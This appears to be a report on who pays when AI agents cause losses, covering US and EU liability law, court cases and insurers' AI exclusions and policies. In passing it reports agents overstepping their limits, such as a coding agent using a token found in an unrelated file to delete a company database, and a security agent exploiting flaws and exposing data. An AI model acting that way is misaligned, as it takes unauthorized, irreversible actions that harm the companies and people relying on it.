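Suppose the EU's new rules apply to two defective agents. One corrupts a consumer's family photos, which cost $900 to recover. The other, the invoice agent, sends $80,000 of a company's money to the wrong supplier.

| | Corrupted family photos | Payment to the wrong supplier |
|---|---|---|
| US product claim | Possible, if the court treats the agent as a product and the photos as property | Generally barred as purely financial loss |
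| EU product claim | Covers the $900 | None, because the loss is purely financial and the victim is a company |
| Effect of the vendor's liability cap | May apply in the US; can't limit the EU claim | Generally applies to the contract claim, subject to national law |
| Likely recovery from the vendor | From nothing to $900 in the US; $900 in the EU | At most $12,000 under the earlier contract, if the vendor broke a promise |

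The consumer's US claim is uncertain partly because of the contract. Under the Restatement, disclaimers don't defeat product claims for injuries to people, but that rule doesn't extend to property, so a vendor could rely on its standard terms in a dispute over lost photos. Under EU law, the consumer would recover nothing for the files themselves if a free backup existed, and compensation for the photos' sentimental value would depend on national law.

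Whether the victim is a business makes little difference for the misdirected payment, because a consumer whose shopping agent sent their savings to a fraudster would still suffer a purely financial loss. The PocketOS deletion would also fall outside the EU directive, because the database belonged to a company and held business data.

### Bills that would change vendors' liability

The AI LEAD Act would bring US law closer to EU law on some points and go further on others. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers for defective design and failure to warn, among other grounds. It would also restrict developers' use of contracts to limit their liability. As introduced, the bill counts financial injury as harm, so it could give the victim of a misdirected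 payment a claim that the economic loss rule now blocks.

The bill has not become law. It will expire if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and another senator would then have to reintroduce it because Durbin is retiring from the Senate.

The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in December 2026 that it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which could help a stranger whose data an agent destroyed. It might do little for a deployer that lost its own money, because a deployer is a customer rather than a third party.

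A bipartisan group of other senators wants to go further and hold both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued this would give companies more incentive to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents.

### Which harms give a vendor reason to limit autonomy?

Product liability gives vendors the clearest reason for caution when an agent can injure someone, such as by driving a vehicle or giving medication. Damages for a serious injury can be large, the victim has a strong reason to sue, and the vendor's contract terms offer little protection. A vendor might reasonably refuse to let such an agent act alone until it has strong evidence that the agent is safe.

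Liability for damaged consumer data gives EU vendors a weaker reason to add safeguards, because few victims may claim for small losses. Suppose a vendor has a million users, and each year its agent corrupts the files of one in 1,000, at an average recovery cost of €400. If every victim claimed, the vendor would owe €400,000 a year, so it would save money by spending €100,000 a year on an undo feature that prevented these losses. If only 5% claimed, it would owe €20,000 and might not bother. At least a quarter of the victims would have to claim for the feature to pay for itself through lower liability. EU law allows consumer groups to sue on behalf of many people, which could make claims over small losses more common.

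An undo feature or a backup can limit the loss while the agent keeps working, so the risk of being sued needn't make the agent less autonomous. Vendors have more reason to require approval when an action could cause serious injury or permanently destroy personal data.

Product liability puts little pressure on vendors of most office agents, because it rarely covers a lost payment, a deleted business database or a day's lost sales. A vendor could double the amount its invoice agent may spend without approval and add almost nothing to its product liability in the US or the EU. Discrimination can lead to claims under other laws, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court let job applicants sue a vendor of screening software.

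## When does the company using an agent answer for what it does?

A company that uses an AI agent usually has to answer for what the agent does, because US contract law and the few relevant rulings treat the agent as the company's tool rather than a separate legal person. A supplier can hold the company to a contract the agent made. Someone who relied on the agent's false statement, or was harmed by the company's carelessness, can sue in tort. Some statutes, such as discrimination laws, also let people sue.

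### An order for 1,000 units instead of 100

Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent to order 100 units at $20 each, and the agent orders 1,000 from a wholesaler's website. The company expected to pay $2,000 and now has a bill for $20,000.

The wholesaler probably has a binding contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Massachusetts's version of one section, *Automated transactions; contracts*, lets such programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The Act generally makes the user responsible for what the program does, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article from the US law firm Proskauer. New York, the only state that hasn't adopted the Act, has its own law on electronic signatures.

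The company could argue that it authorized an order for only 100 units. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to apply the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, to AI agents. Under that law, a company can be liable for an unauthorized deal if its own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. A wholesaler that had filled the agent's orders for months could argue that the company's conduct led it to believe this. The company would also weaken its case if it knowingly kept and sold the extra 900 units, because a court could treat that as approving the order afterwards.

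The Act has separate rules for errors, set out in the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*. The two companies might have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, such as having the wholesaler phone a manager about any order above 300 units. If the buyer followed the procedure and the wholesaler didn't, the buyer could cancel an order that the procedure would have caught. A deployer therefore has a reason to arrange such checks with its suppliers before it lets an agent place orders alone.

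The Act lets a buyer cancel after a mistake in dealing with a seller's automated system, but it covers only errors that a human being makes, so it won't help here. Without an agreed procedure, the buyer has to rely on the general law of mistake. A court might cancel the order if the wholesaler had reason to know that it was wrong, for instance because the buyer had never ordered more than 100 units. If orders for 1,000 were common, the buyer would probably lose. A court could also decide that a buyer that knew its agent made errors had accepted the risk.

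A buyer that loses would not necessarily owe the full $18,000. If the buyer refused the extra 900 units and the wholesaler resold them for $17 each, the buyer would typically owe the $2,700 difference plus the wholesaler's expenses.

Proskauer raises a harder case, in which a developer programs an agent to favor sellers that suit the developer, even when they aren't the best value for the user. The Act treats the intention behind an automated contract as coming from how people program and use the machine, but here the developer and the user want different things. Proskauer still doubts that this conflict would always be enough to shift liability from the user to the developer.

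### The refund a chatbot promised

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It replied that customers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied in time. Air Canada refused because another page on its website ruled out applications after travel.

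British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) on the ground of negligent misrepresentation. To succeed on this ground, a claimant must show that a business that owed them a duty of care carelessly gave them false information, and that they lost money by reasonably relying on it.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called the argument "remarkable". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought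 the total to C$812.02.

The ruling has limited authority. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court. In a message to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" with superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It relied on contract terms that it never produced, and it told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers had no evidence of testing to weigh. A company with good test records and clear terms might do better.

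Even so, the case shows how a company using an agent can be liable for more than the agent's maker is, because negligent misrepresentation covers purely financial losses, which product liability mostly excludes.

A deployer can also be negligent in how it runs an agent. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the company took reasonable care in choosing the vendor, testing and monitoring the agent, keeping people involved and responding to incidents. Blycha and colleagues argue that deployers should now know of the danger because there are published accounts of agents taking unauthorized, irreversible actions. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, a company would struggle to claim that nobody could have expected a coding agent to delete a database. Blycha and colleagues conclude that a responsible director couldn't approve such an agent without limits on its authority and a way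 to revoke that authority.

An employer is generally liable for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, even if the employer itself was careful. Whether a deployer should face similar strict liability for an AI agent remains unsettled. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could deter companies from using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

### California's limit on blaming the AI

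California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, stops companies from blaming an AI system's autonomy for harm, a defense like the one Rivers rejected. The law applies to deployers as well as vendors.

The law does not create strict liability. A defendant can still raise other defenses and present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether someone else was at fault. If an agent emailed a stranger's bank details to a thief, the deployer couldn't escape liability by showing that nobody had told the agent to do it. But the deployer could argue that it had tested the agent and restricted its access, or that a fault in the vendor's model caused the leak.

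AB 316 therefore probably changes few outcomes, since a company that cannot use the autonomy defense may still win by showing that it took care. The law's main effect on autonomy may be to remove an incentive to supervise agents less, because a company could reduce its liability that way if courts accepted the defense.

### When the vendor becomes the employer's agent

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that employers using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In one case, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. He sued Workday, not the employers, under federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability.

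Those laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Workday could be such an agent if its customers had given it the traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. The legal agent would be the company, not its software.

The court gave an example to show why the employer's liability might not be enough. Suppose a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers that use it don't know it does this. The employers wouldn't be liable for intentional discrimination because they didn't intend it. If the law didn't cover the vendor, apparently nobody would be liable for it.

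Most software vendors would fall outside the ruling. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and discard everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would have no part in the decision. Workday's tools allegedly take part by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Because recommendations may count as well, a vendor could still be liable even if a recruiter approves each rejection. Rejections sent in the middle of the night also helped Mobley, because they suggested that no person had reviewed his applications.

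The court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and his claim that Workday was an employment agency. It let him proceed with disparate impact claims, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, whether or not anyone intended that effect.

The case has since grown:

- **May 2025:** the court let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join the age claim, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. It later included people whose applications went through HiredScore, an AI product that Workday had acquired.
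- **March 2026:** the court rejected Workday's argument that job applicants can't bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, adds that it dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim because nothing in the complaint suggested that the software could detect cancer or asthma.
- **June 2026:** the court let claims under California law proceed, although Workday argued that the law didn't cover applicants elsewhere who sought jobs outside the state, as People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed In Lawsuit* (2026) reports.

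None of these rulings found that Workday discriminated against anyone, and other courts need not follow them. HR Dive reports that Workday cited two federal appeals courts that had denied applicants this kind of age claim. Government enforcement has weakened, although private lawsuits can continue. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley early in the case, but Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that an April 2025 executive order directed the agency to stop using disparate impact theory.

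The reasoning also depends on the word "agent" in employment statutes, so it wouldn't make a vendor liable for a misdirected payment. In hiring, it lets applicants sue the vendor as well as the employer, which remains responsible for its own hiring. OpenAI's business contract says that OpenAI is not its customer's legal agent, but such a clause may offer little protection against an applicant who never signed the contract, because the court looked at the work that employers had delegated.

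### Could keeping people on the task become careless?

In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) argues that liability law should eventually push companies to automate. Courts normally judge carelessness by asking what a reasonable person would have done. Abbott proposes that once computers are a safer and practical substitute for people at a task, courts should ask what a computer would have done. Someone who did their best could then be negligent for causing an accident that a computer would have avoided.

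This proposal is not current law, but courts have sometimes required companies to adopt new technology. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court said a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution.

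One objection is that an agent may do better than a person on average but worse on the task that matters. It might pay ordinary invoices more accurately than a clerk but be easier to fool with a forged email. Another is that it's harsh to blame people for failing to match a machine, although negligence law already holds people to a standard that some of them can't meet.

A more basic problem is that companies can combine agents and people. Suppose a clerk paying invoices by hand gets 0.3% of them wrong, for an expected loss of $15 per invoice. The invoice agent from the earlier example has an expected loss of $5 per invoice on its own, but only $1 if the clerk reviews its payments. Abbott's argument would support having the agent prepare payments, but not letting it pay without review. Unnecessary review wastes the company's money, but it is careless toward others only if it makes harm more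 likely, for instance by delaying an urgent response.

Frankfurt Kurnit expects the standard of care to move in the other direction, so that using a fairly autonomous agent with little oversight could later count as negligent, even if it seems reasonable today. Both predictions could come true if courts come to expect companies to use agents and also to check them.

Discrimination law already contains a version of Abbott's idea. Under the federal law on race and sex discrimination, an applicant can win a disparate impact case by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective practice that would have put the applicant's group at less of a disadvantage. If an AI screening tool were demonstrably fairer than a company's recruiters and just as good at finding suitable candidates, a rejected applicant could argue that the company should have used it.

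### What the deployer can recover from its vendor

Lathrop GPM, a US law firm, gives the example of a software company that uses an agent to detect fraud. The agent wrongly flags a customer as a fraudster and disables the customer's account, which puts the software company in breach of its contract with that customer. Whether the company can recover the cost from the agent's vendor depends mostly on their agreement. The firm reviewed several agent vendors' contracts and found that most contained only standard disclaimers and few addressed the particular risks of agents.

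As with the invoice agent, a low liability cap would leave the software company with most of the losses, giving it good reason to have a person review each shutdown. It would have less reason to do so if the vendor repaid most losses, unless the vendor made review a condition of repayment. Frankfurt Kurnit expects vendors to protect themselves by requiring human oversight in their contracts. Lathrop GPM notes that users can often override approval settings. A customer that did this under a contract requiring oversight could lose its right to repayment.

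The software company could also let the agent block a suspicious payment immediately, when delay might help a thief, and have a person decide whether to disable the account.

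## What have insurers stopped covering, and has that slowed the use of agents?

During 2026, many US insurers gained the right to exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies. Nobody has published a count of the policies that contain these exclusions. There is little sign that the exclusions have slowed the use of agents, and the most relevant survey of firms that slowed their AI projects was about errors, not insurance.

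### Why insurers are ending silent cover

Insurers wrote most standard business policies without AI in mind. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that these policies covered AI losses because no clause excluded them. If an agent running a building's heating burst a pipe and flooded a tenant's shop, the landlord's liability insurer would normally treat the claim as if a careless caretaker had caused the flood. Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises policyholders, thinks cyber or property policies may also cover business lost when an AI system fails.

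Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover, meaning policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. The figure comes from Aon, an insurance broker that employs three of the co-authors. It can only be a rough estimate, because insurers rarely ask how their customers use AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most answers in a 2025 survey of 144 Lloyd's of London market participants were based on opinion rather than data.

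Silent cover makes it hard for insurers to price risk. A landlord who uses an AI agent to run the heating pays the same premium as one who employs a caretaker, even if the agent causes twice the damage. Insurers also can't tell how many of their customers rely on the same model. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line, which could pass a whole run of defective products and lead to thousands of identical claims. An Aon executive told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb one $400 million loss, but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*.

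Insurers are mostly acting on losses they fear rather than losses they have paid. In October 2026, the chief executive of Marsh, another large broker, described "very limited claim activity to date" and warned that broad exclusions could cause confusion (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh arranges insurance for businesses, so it has an interest in keeping cover broad.

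The precedent is "silent cyber", the hacking losses that older policies turned out to cover even though insurers had never priced them. In 2019 Lloyd's began requiring its insurers to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses. Such a rule can also help policyholders, because they can't count on cover that a policy doesn't spell out. CSIS cites a February 2026 ruling by a Delaware judge that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

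### What the exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard policy wording that many US insurers use. Its AI exclusions apply to commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that covers a business when it injures someone or damages their property. The policy also covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some privacy and copyright claims. The exclusions are optional for insurers.

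The table uses Verisk's descriptions of its forms, as quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), and includes a broader exclusion from the insurer W.R. Berkley. The examples are invented.

| Exclusion | Policy | What it removes | A loss it could leave uninsured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI | A heating agent floods a tenant's shop |
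| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI | A marketing agent publishes a false claim about a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products sold and work completed | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI | A beam that an agent sized wrongly fails after the builder has finished the job |
| Berkley's exclusion | Directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability | Any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI | An agent wrongly disables a client's account, and the client sues over lost sales |

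ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text and code. Most current agents run on language models, so they fit this definition. Trout and colleagues object that the definition treats a chatbot that waits for its next question the same as an agent that plans and acts for hours. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that some insurers have written their own definitions that specifically include autonomous agents. Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was considering separate exclusions for agents, according to CSIS.

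The ISO forms remove less coverage from a typical office agent's user than their breadth suggests. If the invoice agent sends $80,000 to the wrong account, nobody is injured and no physical property is damaged, so a general liability policy would not have paid even without the forms. Nor would it have paid for most deleted databases, because standard general liability wording doesn't count electronic data as property. CSIS notes that most businesses don't carry the separate crime policy that covers stolen money.

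Berkley's exclusion affects more of what office agents do. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkley has introduced it in errors and omissions, directors and officers, and fiduciary insurance. Errors and omissions insurance covers claims that a company's professional services or products cost a client money, so an agent vendor would turn to it if its product lost a customer's data. Directors and officers insurance covers claims against a company's leaders, and fiduciary insurance covers claims against those who run employee benefit plans. CSIS points out that the word "alleged" in the exclusion could let an insurer refuse a claim just because the plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI.

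*The End of 'Silent AI'?*, an article by the law firm Fenwick, reports that several insurers have added similar "absolute" exclusions to employment practices policies, which cover discrimination claims. An employer sued by applicants like Derek Mobley could then have to pay for its own defense.

None of these exclusions depends on the agent's level of autonomy. *What construction companies should know*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, gives the example of an AI-assisted drawing whose error contributes to a structural failure. The insurer could argue that the exclusion applied even if staff had reviewed and approved the drawing. A company therefore can't restore its cover by having a person check the agent's work, although checking may still prevent the loss.

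### From a published form to an actual policy

ISO published its forms in July 2025, and insurers could start using them in January 2026. An insurer generally has to file a form with a state before adding it to policies there. It then decides which customers get the exclusion, usually when their annual policies are up for renewal.

The best public count of generative AI exclusions covers only state filings. Trades Coverage, a marketplace that sells insurance to contractors, found 4,078 filing records up to July 31, 2026, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). Of these, 2,369 (58%) were in force, meaning the insurer could use the form. An insurer that filed one form in 40 states could account for 40 records without having added the exclusion to a single policy.

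*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites the same 2,369 records, which don't support its headline's claim about policies. The article also lists AIG among the insurers that had filed by April, but CSIS reports that AIG has no current plans to use its exclusion and only wanted the option.

Alana McMullin, a Lathrop GPM lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, thinks the filings mean insurers will probably start using the exclusions soon. It may not be clear how widely insurers use them until more policies come up for renewal. In September 2026, most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

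### When nobody broke in

Cyber insurance matters more for most office agents because it covers lost data, interrupted business and the cost of restoring systems. Cyber insurers have mostly kept covering AI. Fenwick calls cyber policies the most stable source of cover for AI risks, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that leading insurers have added clauses confirming that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure.

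These policies usually require a security event, such as a hacker getting into a network or an employee stealing data, but an agent can cause the same damage using access that its owner gave it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws. The agent exploits one of them, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. There is no outside attacker, and the agent's initial access may have been authorized.

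The PocketOS deletion raises a similar problem. The agent used a valid access token to delete the database, so an insurer could argue that no security failure had occurred. The company could reply that the agent had found the token in an unrelated file and that nobody had authorized the agent to use it. The outcome would depend on how the policy defined unauthorized access. Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures, which would give a company in PocketOS's position a better chance of being covered.

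Cover can also depend on how a policy defines the people it mentions. CSIS cites advice to security chiefs to check how their policies define "user", because an agent's actions may not be covered if the word means only employees and contractors. A similar problem could arise if a forged email tricks the invoice agent. Many fraud clauses cover a company whose employee was deceived into sending money. If the agent paid without asking anyone, the insurer could argue that no employee was deceived. Having a clerk approve payments could preserve the company's cover even if the clerk never caught any fraud, because the company could then say that the fraudster deceived the clerk.

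Reuters spoke to eight executives and to analysts for its August 2026 story, and named three insurers that were reviewing their wording:

- **QBE** said it was adding protection for some new AI risks. If an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, its cyber policies still cover the losses.
- **Beazley** said customers wanted broad cyber policies to include AI risks, and that it was developing new cover.
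- **MSIG** said insurers would have to keep reviewing their policies as AI became able to carry out attacks by itself.

These are statements of intent from companies that sell cyber insurance, and the story doesn't quote any revised clause. It reports that insurers were mostly clarifying existing wording rather than adding exclusions, but some were discussing exclusions for failures that hit many customers at once. Others might not count a costly decision as a cyber event if the agent was working as designed. That would leave a gap in coverage for the most autonomous agents, because they make the most decisions without a person.

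Even a policy that covers AI may pay little. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a company with $5 million of cyber insurance might have only $500,000 available for an AI claim.

### Is insurance the main regulator of AI?

CSIS argues in a paper that insurance has become "the most important de facto regulator of U.S. AI deployment". It reasons that many businesses can't afford to do what they can't insure, so insurers that exclude AI in effect prohibit it. The paper predicts slower adoption but doesn't measure whether adoption has slowed. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent organizations to verify AI systems, paid for the research, and one of the paper's main recommendations is that governments license such organizations.

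The paper reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, citing an April 23, 2026 story in The Information. Trout and colleagues cite the same story for their version of the figure, as does PYMNTS, so all three have a single source. According to PYMNTS, the requests came from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers and concerned general liability policies. The 80% is therefore a share of requests, not of policies or businesses, and it doesn't concern the cyber policies that matter most to office agents.

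A high approval rate is also weak evidence that regulators favor the exclusions, because states mainly check whether a policy form is lawful and clear, and many let insurers use forms for business customers soon after filing them.

Withdrawing insurance can stop an activity when cover is compulsory. CSIS gives the example of 2012, when the US and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Major ports require tankers to have liability insurance, so the ships couldn't unload, and Iran's exports collapsed. But no general US law requires a business to insure its AI agents. Customers often demand proof of general liability insurance, and a contractor can provide that and start work even if its policy excludes AI. Gallagher warns that a contractor could appear to meet a client's insurance requirements while having no cover for AI losses.

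The history of cyber insurance, which CSIS also discusses, is another reason to doubt that exclusions have slowed the use of agents. The first cyber policies of the late 1990s offered narrow cover with low limits, and ISO added exclusions for digital losses to general liability policies over the following two decades. Businesses still moved much of their work online during those years.

CSIS quotes two insurance law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who predicted in May 2026 that fears that AI will be hard to insure "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They pointed out that insurers were already paying some AI claims under existing policies. Several insurers now sell policies written for AI, though with fairly low limits. CSIS replies that better data and standards would help that market grow sooner.

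CSIS makes a stronger case that a small vendor without AI cover could lose sales in the future if cyber and errors and omissions insurers followed Berkley and customers began to ask for proof of cover. Neither change had become common by late 2026.

### An exclusion nobody has noticed

An exclusion can discourage a company from using agents only if the company knows about it. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, told insurance brokers in November that most of their clients hadn't checked their cover. Gallagher finds that many project owners and public agencies still assume standard liability policies give them broad protection. Fenwick adds that insurers sometimes narrow cover by revising definitions rather than adding a clearly labeled exclusion, so a customer may find out only when it makes a claim. Brokers and law firms have a reason to stress this danger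 because they earn money from reviewing policies, but they also see many policies.

The invoice agent shows the difference that knowing makes. Suppose a policy silently covers all the agent's wrong payments, at a premium that doesn't depend on how the company uses AI. The agent saves $5 of staff time per invoice. As before, its errors cost an average of $5 per invoice without review. With review, the clerk and the remaining errors together cost $4. Suppose the insurer then excludes AI from the policy.

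| Company's position | What it does | Average gain per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | Lets the agent pay without review | $5 |
| Lost cover and knows it | Has a clerk review payments | $1 |
| Lost cover and doesn't know | Lets the agent pay without review | $0 |

The informed company keeps the agent but lowers its autonomy level. If the agent saved only $3.50 per invoice, the informed company would do better to stop using it. The uninformed company would change nothing in either case, and at the lower saving it would lose an average of $1.50 per invoice. An exclusion can therefore lead to more supervision, less use of agents, or uninsured losses. A survey that only asked whether companies used AI would miss the extra supervision.

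### What companies say about slowing down

Trout and colleagues report that about 60% of business leaders said they had "intentionally slowed implementation" of AI because they worried it might make mistakes or malfunction. They take the figure from a January 2026 World Economic Forum article and don't describe the sample. The wording concerns AI in general, not agents, and doesn't mention insurance. The figure also doesn't show how long the delays lasted or whether the projects went ahead.

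Trout and colleagues connect this with another survey, in which over 90% of respondents wanted insurance tailored to generative AI. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, surveyed 600 people who make decisions about corporate insurance in six countries. More than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for such cover. People who buy insurance for a living may be unusually keen on it, and their answers didn't commit them to paying. The result suggests demand for insurance, but not that its absence delayed adoption.

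In July 2025, the consulting firm Capgemini, which sells AI services, published a survey about AI agents that covered 1,500 executives at large companies in 14 countries. Only 2% of the companies had deployed agents at full scale and 12% at partial scale. The share of executives who trusted fully autonomous agents had fallen from 43% to 27% in a year. ISO's exclusions can't have caused either result, because ISO published them that same month and insurers couldn't use them until January 2026.

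Evidence from after January 2026 mostly suggests that use has grown. The most relevant figures are about contractors, because 3,955 of the 4,078 filing records are for types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy. ServiceTitan, which sells software to contractors, surveyed more than 1,000 industry leaders for its 2026 report. Rosanes reports that 38% of contractors saw a measurable business impact from AI, up from 17% in 2025. The question wasn't about agents, and many of those contractors may not have had an exclusion yet, but a rise of that size would be unlikely if insurers had effectively prohibited AI.

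Spending data are weaker evidence of the exclusions' effect than vendors' behavior. Trout and colleagues cite growth of over 300% in business spending on advanced AI in 2025, a figure from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Most of that growth came before insurers could use the ISO forms. Anthropic made automatic review the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, when more than 2,000 exclusion filings were already in force. This suggests that Anthropic didn't expect lost insurance to deter its customers, though it doesn't show how much autonomy the average company allows.

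### Other reasons for going slowly

Reliability has the most direct support, since the 60% figure is about errors and malfunctions. Trout and colleagues also argue that agents' capabilities are improving faster than their consistency. But reliability isn't entirely separate from insurance, because a company may tolerate a few errors if an insurer pays for them, then slow its use of agents once it has to pay for them itself.

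Security is another common worry. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, 87% of respondents named AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. The survey measured concern, not whether companies delayed using agents. Even a fully insured company might keep an agent away from its bank account, because a policy that repays stolen money can't make leaked data secret again.

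Companies may also struggle to connect agents to their systems. An invoice agent, for example, is of little use to a firm that keeps its orders on paper. In Capgemini's survey, fewer than one in five organizations reported high data readiness.

Cost can stop a project even when the agent works well. If the agent saves $2 of staff time per invoice but each invoice needs a $3 review, the firm loses $1 per invoice, however good its insurance is. Insurance would matter more to a small firm that expects to gain from an agent but couldn't survive one very large loss.

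Renewal dates offer a way to separate these explanations. Suppose two similar companies use the same agent, and only one receives an AI exclusion when its policy renews in March. If insurance matters, that company should lower the agent's payment limit, require more approvals or give the agent less work soon after March, and the other should not. A more reliable model, a price cut or news of a serious security incident should affect both companies at about the same time. If integration is the obstacle, companies with older systems should adopt agents more slowly, regardless of what their policies cover.

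The comparison would need vendors' records of how much each agent does and how often people approve its actions, matched with insurers' records of which policies contain exclusions. Researchers would also have to ask whether each company knew about its exclusion. Companies in states that rejected an exclusion would make a better comparison group than companies that happen not to have one. Insurers may add exclusions first for the customers that use AI most aggressively, while a regulator's decision doesn't depend on how any one company uses its agents. CSIS notes that each state regulator sees only its own filings, and it proposes a national map of what insurers have excluded. To test whether exclusions affect autonomy, researchers would need that map to include the number of policies with each exclusion as well as the forms insurers have filed.

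## What do insurers who cover AI agents ask for in return?

Insurers that name AI agents in their policies generally want to test or review an agent before they cover it. The most detailed standard in use also requires logs, limits on the agent's tools and repeated testing, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. Insurers say safer agents get better terms, but the two best-documented sellers publish no premiums, so outsiders can't tell whether a less autonomous agent costs less to insure.

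### The policies on sale

Much of the affirmative cover for agents comes from specialist firms that design and sell policies on behalf of larger insurers. One is Armilla, which Lloyd's describes in *Armilla AI* as the first firm in its market to deal only in AI liability. Armilla began selling a standalone policy in April 2025 and raised its highest coverage limit to $25 million in January 2026.

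Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* lists six kinds of cover. One covers claims arising from an agent's actions, including wrong decisions and failures to escalate a problem to a person. The others cover inaccurate outputs, harmful outputs such as defamation, data leaks, damage to other people's property, and investigations by regulators. Armilla pays at most $5 million per model, so a company that insures only one model can't get the full $25 million.

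Nearly all of this is liability cover, so it probably wouldn't repay the $80,000 that the invoice agent sent to a fraudster, because that money was the deployer's own. A bookkeeping firm whose agent lost a client's $80,000 would be more likely to be covered, because the client could claim against the firm.

In Armilla's example of an insured agent, a procurement firm's policy also sets an accuracy target. The agent falls below the target and places clients' orders with the wrong suppliers, and the policy covers the clients' claims. Such terms protect a company if its agent gets worse, but not against the agent's normal errors. Suppose a firm used the invoice agent to pay clients' bills under a policy with a 99.8% target. The agent gets 99.9% of payments right, so the firm would bear the cost of the agent's usual 120 errors a year. The insurer would start paying only if the errors more than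 doubled.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up, insures both AI vendors and their customers, according to Insurance Journal (2025). AIUC says its policies cover up to $50 million in losses (Coverager, *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*).

| | AIUC | Armilla |
|---|---|---|
| Who can buy cover | AI vendors and their customers | Companies that build or use AI |
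| Losses named | Financial loss from false outputs and data leaks, in the ElevenLabs policy | Third-party claims over errors, outputs, agents' actions, leaks and property damage; some regulatory costs |
| Highest limit | $50 million, by its own account | $25 million per company and $5 million per model |
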